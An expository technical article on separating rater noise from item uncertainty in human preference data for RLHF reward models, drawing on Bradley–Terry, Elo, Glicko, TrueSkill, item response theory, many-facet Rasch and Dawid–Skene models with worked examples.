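# Separating rater noise from item uncertainty in Bayesian models of human preference data

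## How preference data become a reward model, and why votes split

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. A person reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and picks one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on many thousands of these choices so that it can score responses no person has read. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

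People who judge the same two responses often disagree, partly because of the responses themselves and partly because people differ in care and taste. Statistical models of raters try to separate these two sources of disagreement, using methods developed for chess ratings and school examinations.

### From votes to a reward

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The prompt and its two responses form a comparison, and the person who labels it is a rater. Raters often give more detailed answers than the label records. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work. The developers still reduced answers on the eight-point scale to a binary signal for training. The chosen response may be wrong, because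 the label records only which of the two the rater thought was better. Labels are also expensive, with a smaller data vendor contract costing about $500,000.

Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it returns a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to votes:

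P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

The difference Δ is the margin, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives A an even chance, a margin of 1 gives it 73 percent and a margin of 3 gives it 95 percent. Only differences count, as Lambert points out: adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities where they were. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

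loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is near zero when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and it grows with the gap when the model scores the rejected one higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values.

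Reward modelling applies the Bradley-Terry formula to responses that typically appear in only one comparison each. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models. There, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A single comparison is too little to estimate a response's reward, so the reward model has to predict it from the text, using what it has learned from votes on other responses. A careless vote can therefore change the rewards of responses that the rater never saw.

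After training, the reward model stands in for human judgment while an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. If the reward model strongly favours one side of a question that people disagree about, the language model learns to take that side.

### What the standard fit leaves out

The loss contains two rewards and a label, but no term for who gave the label or whether that person would give it again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity, the date and momentary errors of judgment.

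According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets keep each rater's labels, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 provides aggregated scores without rater identities. MultiPref is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled anonymous votes, given unlimited data and every pairing of the responses, ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking does not reflect how much a choice matters to each voter. They imagine a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model scores that information lower, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority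 a good deal. In a related result, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with unlimited votes and only two types of rater, no algorithm can recover the average of the raters' rewards for every possible population.

The formula also does not specify where the randomness in the votes comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each rater decides without randomness, adding a personal bias to the reward of each response and picking the one with the higher total. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution across raters, the result is the Bradley–Terry probability. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of comparison instead. A probability of 0.7 may therefore mean that seven in ten raters prefer a response, or that a single rater would pick it seven times in ten.

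### Seven votes out of ten

Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and seven prefer A. Developers commonly take the majority vote and record one label, "A preferred", just as they would if all ten raters had preferred A. For that comparison alone, the loss then keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. If a developer keeps all ten votes instead, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.7, at a margin of about 0.85. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such vote shares as soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A soft label preserves the share of raters who disagreed with the majority, but not their reasons.

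The three dissenters may have skimmed, misread the instructions or clicked on the wrong side, and would have chosen A if they had been more careful. In that case, the margin of 0.85 is too small, and the developer should discount their votes or ask them again.

Perhaps A and B are almost equally good. Each rater sees little difference between them, leans slightly towards A and might answer differently an hour later. A small margin is then the correct result, and better raters would not make it much larger.

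The raters may also hold stable but opposite preferences, which makes the comparison contested. In a MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. A rater who likes short answers will pick the shorter one again if asked tomorrow. No single margin describes such a group, and the developer has to decide whose preference the language model should follow, or whether it should adapt to the user.

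With only ten raters, the same count can result from which raters happened to be chosen. If the wider population of raters splits evenly, a panel of ten will still give one side or the other at least seven votes about 34 percent of the time. More raters would fix this but do little for the other three problems.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and notes that they interact, as when unclear instructions make raters inconsistent.

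*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most disagreement between raters reflects individual taste rather than rater error. Using the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the study found that raters disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of MultiPref comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons. These figures exclude comparisons where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, which removes many close pairs. The researchers then read samples by hand and traced over 75 percent of the disagreements to matters such as length, technical complexity or an underspecified prompt.

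That is good evidence against treating every minority vote as a mistake, but weaker evidence about how many are mistakes. The researchers assigned causes after the fact, from the text of the responses, and their agreement on those causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many pairs differ in length, including pairs on which a tired rater slips, so a difference in length may not be what caused the disagreement. Four different people labelled each MultiPref comparison, so the votes do not show whether a dissenter would vote the same way again.

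Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote. When raters disagreed, the models favoured one response about as strongly as when raters agreed, and training on every vote did not fix this.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics deals with a shortage of votes by assigning probabilities to the possible explanations and revising them as votes arrive. The prior is the probability of an explanation before anyone has voted. The likelihood is the probability of the actual votes if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two for each explanation and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, which is the probability of each explanation given the votes.

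Take two explanations for the seven votes. Either the wider population of raters splits evenly, or 80 percent of it prefers A. With no reason to favour one over the other, each starts with a prior of 0.5. An even population gives exactly seven A votes in ten with probability 0.117, and the 80 percent population does so with probability 0.201. The posterior for the second explanation is

(0.5 × 0.201) / (0.5 × 0.201 + 0.5 × 0.117) = 0.63

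So a vote that looks like a comfortable win has moved the odds from even to about 1.7 to 1.

A fuller analysis allows the share to take any value between 0 and 1. If all values are equally probable before any votes, then after 7 votes out of 10, 95 percent of the posterior probability lies between 0.39 and 0.89. After 70 votes out of 100, the range narrows to 0.60 to 0.78. The prior matters most when there are few votes, as is usual in preference data.

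This calculation estimates only the share of raters who would vote for A. Slips, a close pair and steady disagreement can all produce a share of 0.7, so even a very precise estimate of the share is not enough to distinguish them. Bayesian rater models therefore add unknowns, such as each rater's reliability, and give each of those a prior too.

### Why rater noise is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty

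Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data of the same kind would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability that would remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally probable, but can resolve that uncertainty with a dictionary, which is no help in predicting the toss. The predicted probability alone does not reveal the difference, since a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a probability of one half for heads. In the running example, the wide range from 0.39 to 0.89 reflects epistemic uncertainty about the share. The next rater's vote would stay unpredictable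 even if the share were known exactly, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

The aleatoric part includes more than rater noise, the variation that comes from raters' slips, moods and habits. Votes on a close pair or a contested comparison are unpredictable even when no rater has made an error.

The aleatoric part also depends on what the dataset records. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it, and Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the rater's identity as an example of an omitted variable. Their argument uses the standard identity that the variance of the votes equals the average variance within each rater's own votes plus the variance between raters' averages. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. If A's share of the votes is 0.7, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and three populations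 of raters divide it differently between the within-rater and between-rater parts.

| Population behind a share of 0.7 | Variance within raters | Variance between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Close pair: every rater picks A 70 percent of the time | 0.21 | 0 |
| Slips: 40 percent of raters always pick A, 60 percent guess | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Steady disagreement: 70 percent always pick A, 30 percent always pick B | 0 | 0.21 |

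If the data don't include rater identities, all 0.21 counts as aleatoric in every row. Once the model is given those identities and enough votes from each person, it can predict the right-hand column, so steady disagreement leaves no randomness. The middle column doesn't measure carelessness, because a conscientious rater also gives inconsistent answers when a pair is close.

Slips can bias the estimated preference as well as add variance. Suppose every rater would choose A on reflection, but each slips three times in ten. The share choosing A settles at 0.7 instead of 1, however many votes are collected. Gruber and colleagues show that even errors equally likely in both directions bias the fitted probability unless the true answers are evenly balanced. They class this bias as model uncertainty, which they treat as epistemic even though a larger sample does not reduce it. Young (2026), in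 *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on which data one can collect. More single votes from anonymous raters would not show whether the minority had slipped. Repeat labels, in which the same rater judges the same comparison twice, would help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) measures persistent disagreement by how much more often two different raters disagree than one rater disagrees with themselves.

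Researchers draw these distinctions differently because they use them for different purposes. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats annotation as a measurement, with rater unreliability as noise in the instrument and disagreement among reliable raters as a property of the item. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates a rater's own noise, genuine disagreement and a lack of labels, then adds the first two together because only their sum matters for deciding where to buy more labels. Combining them is reasonable for that purpose, but not for a reward model that will be used to train a language model, because developers should correct raters' mistakes but not differences in their values.

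Methods that attach uncertainty to rewards commonly assume that the votes are random but the reward behind them is a fixed function, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. This assumption, which *RewardUQ* (2026) states explicitly, treats both carelessness and divided values as randomness in the votes. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data. For a reward model, the more exact question is whether its uncertainty about a comparison concerns the responses or the people who judged them.

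## Rating systems for players: Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill

Chess organisers face a version of the reward modeller's problem. They see who won each game but not how strong the players are, and the weaker player sometimes wins. The Elo system estimates each player's strength with a single number. Glicko adds a measure of how uncertain that number is. TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for online games, includes this uncertainty too and adds an explicit term for the luck in a single game.

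### Elo

Arpad Elo, a physicist, developed his system in 1959, and the world chess federation adopted it in 1970. Before a game, the gap between the two ratings gives an expected score E for player A. In the usual chess version,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with a margin of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. After the game,

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S − E)

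where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant. The opponent loses whatever A gains. With K at 24, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. A win is a surprise and earns 18 points, while a loss costs only 6.

Reward models learn in much the same way as Elo. The slope of the loss −log σ(Δ) has size 1 − σ(Δ), so each training step pushes the margin Δ in proportion to how unexpected the label was. *The Player Kernel* (Maystre, Kristof and colleagues, 2016) describes Elo as a simple gradient update for the Bradley–Terry model. A standard reward model also has Elo's main limitation, because it returns a score with no indication of how much evidence supports it.

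In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, the statistician Mark Glickman (2000) writes that Elo's "fundamental weakness" is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. It uses the same K to update a beginner's rating after their third game and a veteran's after their three-thousandth. Chess organizations work around this by calling a rating provisional until the player has completed, say, 20 games.

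### Glicko

The Glicko system replaces the patch with a second number. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, wanted a method light enough to rate tens of thousands of players regularly. Glicko stores a rating r and a ratings deviation RD, which is the standard deviation of the uncertainty about the player's ability. New players usually start at 1500 with an RD of 350. For a single game against opponent j, the update is

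g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD_j²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − r_j)/400))

1/RD_new² = 1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E)

r_new = r + q × RD_new² × g × (S − E)

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and discounts a result against an opponent whose strength is uncertain. The third line adds the information from the game to what was already known about the player. An even game, with E near 0.5, adds the most information. The last line uses the surprise S − E again, but replaces the constant K with the player's remaining uncertainty.

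Suppose a newcomer with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350 beats an established player with the same rating and an RD of 50. The newcomer's rating rises 175 points to 1675, and their RD falls to 248. The established player loses about 5 points. Elo with a K of 24 would have moved both ratings by 12 points. Glickman notes in *Glicko-Boost* that players with large deviations typically see large rating changes. Glicko also increases the deviation again between games.

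### TrueSkill

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) goes further and describes how a game produces its result. Player i has a skill s_i, and a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i represents what the system knows about it. (Here σ is a standard deviation unless it is followed by brackets, as in σ(Δ), which is still the logistic function.) In each game, the player's performance is drawn from a normal distribution around s_i with standard deviation β, and the player with the higher performance wins. On Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, new players start at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (8.33), and β is half of that σ, 4.17.

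If player i beats player j and the game allows no draws, the winner's numbers change as follows:

c² = 2β² + σ_i² + σ_j², and t = (μ_i − μ_j)/c

new μ_i = μ_i + (σ_i²/c) × v(t)

new σ_i² = σ_i² × (1 − (σ_i²/c²) × w(t))

Here v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t)(v(t) + t), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The loser's mean falls by (σ_j²/c) × v(t), and the loser's σ shrinks in the same way as the winner's.

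Before the game, the winner's performance minus the loser's has a normal distribution with standard deviation c. The win rules out negative differences, which raises the mean by an amount set by v and narrows the distribution by an amount set by w. Each player's skill distribution is then no longer exactly normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance and uses that as the prior for the next game.

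The function v is larger when the result is more surprising. If a favourite has a mean of 30 and an underdog a mean of 20, each with a σ of 2, the favourite should win 94 percent of the time. A win by the favourite moves each mean by less than 0.1, while an upset moves each by 1.2. The update also depends on σ_i², so the same upset would move the mean of a player with a larger σ much further.

TrueSkill's main contribution to the problem of split votes is to separate uncertainty about a player's skill (σ) from the variability of a single performance (β). In machine learning terms, σ is epistemic uncertainty and β is aleatoric. Each game reduces σ but leaves β unchanged. If two players' skills differ by exactly β, the better one still wins 76 percent of the time after ten thousand games, when σ is close to zero.

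Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill and Elo on thousands of games from the trial release of Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill picked the wrong winner 32.4 percent of the time and Elo 33.2 percent. In small team games, Elo was slightly more accurate. In a harder test, each system predicted the fifth of games that the other rated most evenly matched. TrueSkill's error rate in one-against-one games was then 30.8 percent, and Elo's was 40.6 percent. TrueSkill's fuller model therefore helped mostly in identifying which games were really close.

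### The same vote from a better or worse judge

Two responses, A and B, can take the place of the players. Both start at a mean of 25 and a σ of 8.33, and a rater prefers A. The means are equal, so t is 0, v is 0.80 and w is 0.64. With the usual β of 4.17, c is 13.2. A's mean rises by 69.4/13.2 × 0.80, or 4.2 points, and its σ falls to 7.2. If the judgment is twice as noisy, with a β of 8.33, c grows to 16.7 and the same vote raises A's mean by only 3.3 points.

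| β of the judgment | A's new mean | B's new mean | New σ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 29.7 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| 4.17 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| 8.33 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 8.2 |

A vote from a noisier judge should change the ratings less and leave more uncertainty. Even a single vote from a perfect judge leaves a good deal of uncertainty, because it shows only which item is better, not by how much.

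Over many votes, however, more noise implies a larger skill gap for the same win rate, because it takes a larger difference to win as often when judgments are noisier. If A keeps winning seven votes in ten, a β of 4.17 implies a gap of 3.1 points, and a β of 8.33 implies 6.2. Setting β too low for careless raters therefore gives each vote too much weight and still underestimates the gap.

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill all use one noise level for every game. TrueSkill's formula for c² has no term for the rater, so a careful rater and a careless one have the same influence. Every vote also lowers σ, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. If raters clicked at random, or disagreed and split evenly, A and B would end up with nearly equal means and a small σ, much as if careful raters had found them equally good. A small σ means only that the votes have determined the rating precisely under the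 assumed β.

### What has no counterpart in chess

A response corresponds to a player, its reward to the player's skill, a judgment to a game and the label to the result. Performance is harder to map because a response, unlike a chess player, does not have good and bad days. Its words stay the same, but the impression they make on a reader varies. β represents randomness in the players' performance, but in preference data this randomness comes from the raters and from how hard the comparison is to judge.

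A chess game also has no judge, because the rules determine the result no matter who records it, whereas every preference label is someone's judgment.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the difference in rewards by a measure of how hard the two responses are to evaluate:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r_A − r_B) / √((V_A² + V_B²)/2) )

Setting both V terms to 1 gives the standard reward model. The paper compares this to using one rating scale for chess, Go and poker, because some prompts are much harder to judge than others. It suggests learning V from the data, which would let hard comparisons count for less. But V depends only on the prompt and the response, so it would still not distinguish a careless rater from a careful one.

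Ignoring such differences can compress the ratings. Herbrich and colleagues found that on Xbox Live, games of chance such as UNO and single-game backgammon produced a narrow spread of skills, while realistic racing games produced a wide one. With β fixed, the model can fit nearly random results only by giving players similar skills. Rewards fitted to careless votes should bunch together for the same reason, and a developer could easily mistake the responses for equally good ones.

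### Most responses play only once

Rating systems also depend on players competing repeatedly. Each new game updates a rating built on earlier ones, and chains of common opponents place players who have never met on the same scale. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but Sun and colleagues point out that preference datasets often contain only N/2 comparisons.

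If a developer ran TrueSkill on such a dataset with the Xbox settings, every chosen response would end with a rating of 29.2 and every rejected one with 20.8, all with a σ of 7.2. The ratings would only repeat the labels. No chain of comparisons would connect the responses to one prompt with the responses to another.

Sports analysts have a similar difficulty with national football teams, which usually play no more than ten matches a year and keep changing their line-ups. Maystre and colleagues treat a team's strength as the sum of its players' skills, so they can use club matches between some of the same players to estimate the strength of national teams. Their data held about 15 times as many club matches as international ones. They scored forecasts by log loss, where lower is better and giving a win, draw and loss equal probability scores 1.099. The model was slightly better than bookmakers'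 odds for the 2012 European Championship (0.939 against 0.953) and worse in 2016 (1.067 against 1.020).

In a reward model, features of the text such as length, tone and correctness take the place of a team's line-up. Herbrich and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2006, ranking web pages by their words instead of giving each page its own rating. Sun and colleagues add that when scores come from features, raters can also compare responses to different prompts, and they argue that these comparisons can be more useful for training a reward model.

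Sharing information between items through their features makes sparse data usable, but it changes what uncertainty means. In TrueSkill, a player's σ falls when that player plays. In a feature-based model, the uncertainty about a response depends on how many training votes involve texts the model represents as similar, and on whether that similarity is related to quality. Football analysts can use known features, such as who was on the pitch, but a reward model has to learn its features from the same noisy votes.

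### TrueSkill as a way to combine votes

TrueSkill suits annotation projects in which a modest number of items are compared repeatedly. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) reports that researchers had already used it to rank translation systems, grammar correctors and recorded speech from human judgments. It is now commonly used to compare AI systems. In *UI-Bench* (2025), experts choose between the outputs of two AI design tools. Every tool starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33 on each of 30 prompts, and its final score is its average μ over the prompts. Rating the tools separately on each prompt avoids treating easy and hard prompts as equivalent.

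Some projects also train models on the ratings. *UrbanAlign* (2026) converts people's votes on pairs of images into TrueSkill ratings, with β fixed at 4.17, and uses the differences in μ as targets for a second model. The targets do not include σ, so the second model cannot distinguish a difference based on a few votes from one based on many.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme asked crowdworkers to place 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative (0) to very liberal (100), and ran a variant of TrueSkill with fixed end points on the resulting pairwise choices. It ordered the statements well but compressed the scale. A statement with a reference score of 100 came out at 76, and one with a score of 0 came out at 30. Comparisons show which statement is more liberal, but not how far either is from the end of the scale. The compression disappeared when they used the same workers' numerical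 scores instead of their choices.

The two authors gave every worker the same weight because they wanted to reach the existing consensus, "biased or otherwise", faster, not to correct people's judgments. That aim is sensible for a benchmark, but a faster method also reaches the raters' shared mistakes faster.

### Choosing the next pair

Ratings with a σ can also help decide which pair to show next. As the number of items grows, comparing every pair soon takes too many judgments. *GitRanking* (Sas, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) ranked 301 software topics, which form 45,150 pairs. It used an algorithm that estimates how informative each possible comparison would be and picks the most informative ones. Placing a new topic in the finished ranking takes about 15 judgments.

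TrueSkill has its own measure of a good pairing, match quality, which Xbox Live uses to find opponents:

q = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)²/(2c²))

A match can be fair without being very informative, so Herbrich and colleagues are only partly right when they remark that the two coincide because both have unpredictable outcomes. Two newcomers with equal means and a σ of 8.33 have a match quality of 0.45. Two veterans with equal means and a σ of 1 have a match quality of 0.97, but a result between them would move each mean by only 0.13 points, compared with 4.2 for the newcomers. The veterans' game is unpredictable because of β, and another result would provide little information about β. An annotation project that chose pairs by match quality alone would spend its budget on pairs already known to be close.

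In practice, projects also use uncertainty to choose comparisons. Sakaguchi and Van Durme first select the items with the largest variance, then use match quality to find partners for them. In their word-frequency test, combining this selection with numerical scores was about as accurate with two judgments per word as ordinary scoring was with three. *UI-Bench* adds the two σ values to its selection score. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), which rates video-generation models, favours models with few comparisons. It stops when the average uncertainty is low enough and the correlations among the last three rankings are above 0.95.

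These rules distribute votes across items without trying to separate the causes of disagreement. *UI-Bench* penalises pairs that an expert has already seen, which covers more pairs efficiently but discourages the repeat labels that would show how often an expert changes their mind. A stopping rule based on σ can also mark a ranking as finished when the raters are unreliable, because σ falls with every vote they cast.

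*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotion in video, uses TrueSkill to choose which videos to compare but not to produce the final scores. Raters watched two videos and either said which ranked higher on one dimension, such as how positive the emotion was, or said that the two were similar. After each judgment, TrueSkill updated provisional scores with the same β for everyone. Half of the scheduled pairs matched videos whose scores were uncertain and similar. Another 30 percent compared a video with one whose score was already fixed, and the remaining 20 percent linked distant parts of the scale to keep the comparisons from splitting into separate groups. At intervals the researchers refitted all the scores together, this time with an estimate of each rater's reliability.

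The project collected 35,639 human judgments. In a small check on one dimension, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average ratings of 15 volunteers. Gao and colleagues estimated the cost at about 64 percent of that of conventional rating. Conventional rating would have needed about 33,500 sessions, so the saving came from easier judgments rather than fewer.

They rejected TrueSkill for the final scores because it cannot assess the reliability of individual judgments, but their experiments do not test how much this matters. In the comparison they report, five AI models voted as a committee and passed on one combined verdict per pair, so the refit had no individual raters to tell apart. TrueSkill's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.73 after refitting with the same rule for choosing pairs and 0.76 after refitting with all three kinds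 of pair.

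## Test theory: separating the person from the question

A pupil who gets an exam question wrong may be weak, or the question may be hard. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that test developers use to estimate the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty separately. Some later versions add the examiner who marks the answers. Others work without an answer key, which preference datasets also lack.

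### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest of these models in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question as the opponent. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, and a person 2 points above it has an 88 percent chance. As with rewards, only differences matter, so analysts have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

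A single wrong answer could mean that the pupil is weak or that the question is hard. The model can separate these explanations because each pupil answers many questions and many pupils answer each question. A wrong answer lowers the estimate of the pupil's ability if most of the class got the question right, but if even the best pupils missed it, the estimate of the question's difficulty rises instead.

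The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply a question separates able from less able people:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Take two questions with the same difficulty, b = 1, and different discriminations.

| Ability θ | Question 1 (a = 2) | Question 2 (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A correct answer to question 1 multiplies the odds that a pupil has ability 2 rather than 0 by 7.4. For question 2 the factor is only 1.6. Fisher information, which here is a² × P × (1 − P), measures how informative an answer is about ability. For a pupil with ability 1, one answer to question 1 carries as much information as sixteen answers to questions like the second.

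Followers of Rasch reject the extra parameter. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that in this tradition the data must fit the model, and a poor fit is a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the idea of what the test measures. In the table, the weakest pupil finds question 1 harder than question 2, while the strongest finds it easier, so which question is harder depends on the pupil. In the Rasch model, the order of difficulty is the same for everyone.

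### Adding the rater

An essay has no answer key, so its mark depends on the examiner. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, includes the examiner's severity. For two neighbouring marks, k − 1 and k,

log( P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1) ) = θ − b − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the work, b is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and the threshold τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to mark k. Criteria can differ in difficulty; high marks for accuracy, for example, may be harder to earn than high marks for fluency. Suppose a response has θ = 1, and b and τ_k are both 0. In a choice between "fair" and "good", a lenient rater with ρ = −1 picks "good" 88 percent of the time, and a severe one with ρ = 1 picks it half the time.

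Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale, which is called central tendency. The model can represent this by giving each rater their own thresholds. On a three-mark scale, a rater with thresholds at −2 and 2 gives an average response (θ − b − ρ = 0) the middle mark 79 percent of the time, while a rater with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 does so 45 percent of the time. The first rater gives a good response (θ − b − ρ = 1.5) the top mark 37 percent of the time, and the second does so 71 percent of the time.

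AI raters have such habits too. Sachdeva and Boudol placed 33 language models on a scale that human raters had already calibrated for hateful comments. The more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), which on this scale means slower to call a comment hateful. They also found that agreement can hide a badly designed scale. Nine models agreed fairly well about whether comments called for violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the thresholds between their five possible answers were out of order.

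The standard model still assumes that all raters are equally consistent. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), generalized versions relax this assumption, though they usually keep each rater's severity constant across everything that person marks.

Severity matters much less when raters compare responses instead of scoring them individually. A harsh rater subtracts the same ρ from both scores, so it cancels in the difference, (θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B. This is a good reason to collect comparisons, although central tendency can remain if raters choose between answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", and inconsistency remains in any format.

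### Adjusting ratings of AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the many-facet model to ratings from an early OpenAI study of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The dataset holds 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Raters who scored the same summary agreed only modestly, with weighted kappas ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy.

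For each of the 19 sources, the researchers fitted one model without rater terms and one with a severity and a set of thresholds for each rater. Most severities were near zero, but three raters were consistently lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

The adjustment changed the ranking. On raw averages, the best language model was T5, which had been trained on human-written news summaries, followed by a second model with similar training and then a model trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5, the second model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters who favoured the middle marks had lowered the raw scores of the larger of these two models.

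The evidence for differences between raters is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater equally harsh to every source would lower all 19 averages by about the same amount and barely change their order. Harshness can reorder the sources only if raters apply it unevenly. Fitting each source separately allows for that, but a rater who marks down one model's summaries may think they are worse. If the adjustment treats this opinion as harshness, it raises a score that should have stayed low. Because the sources were fitted separately, the adjusted scores also may not share a common scale. The researchers tried a single model with a term for the source but could not estimate it. They describe their results as a proof of concept, and there is no outside standard to show which ranking is right.

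### Tests without an answer key

The many-facet model estimates a quality on a continuous scale. Other questions, such as whether a tooth is decayed, have a definite answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates on such questions even when nobody knows the true answers.

Their model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. If the true labels were known, the matrices would follow by counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. The algorithm starts with neither and alternates between them:

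1. Guess the true label of each item, for example from the shares of the votes.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate each rater's confusion matrix by counting, with uncertain items counted fractionally.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label. For label k, multiply how common k is by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if k were true, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
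4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that one rater is 90 percent accurate and two others are each 60 percent accurate, and labels A and B are equally common. The first rater votes A and the other two vote B. The likelihood of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct. A therefore has a probability of 0.8, even though two of the three raters chose B.

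In the original example, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them graded every patient three times. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic refitted these data with a Bayesian version of the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023). The original algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are implausible for human raters. Pullin and colleagues avoid this with a prior equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings at 60 percent accuracy. Their model was almost certain of the grade for 40 of the 45 patients.

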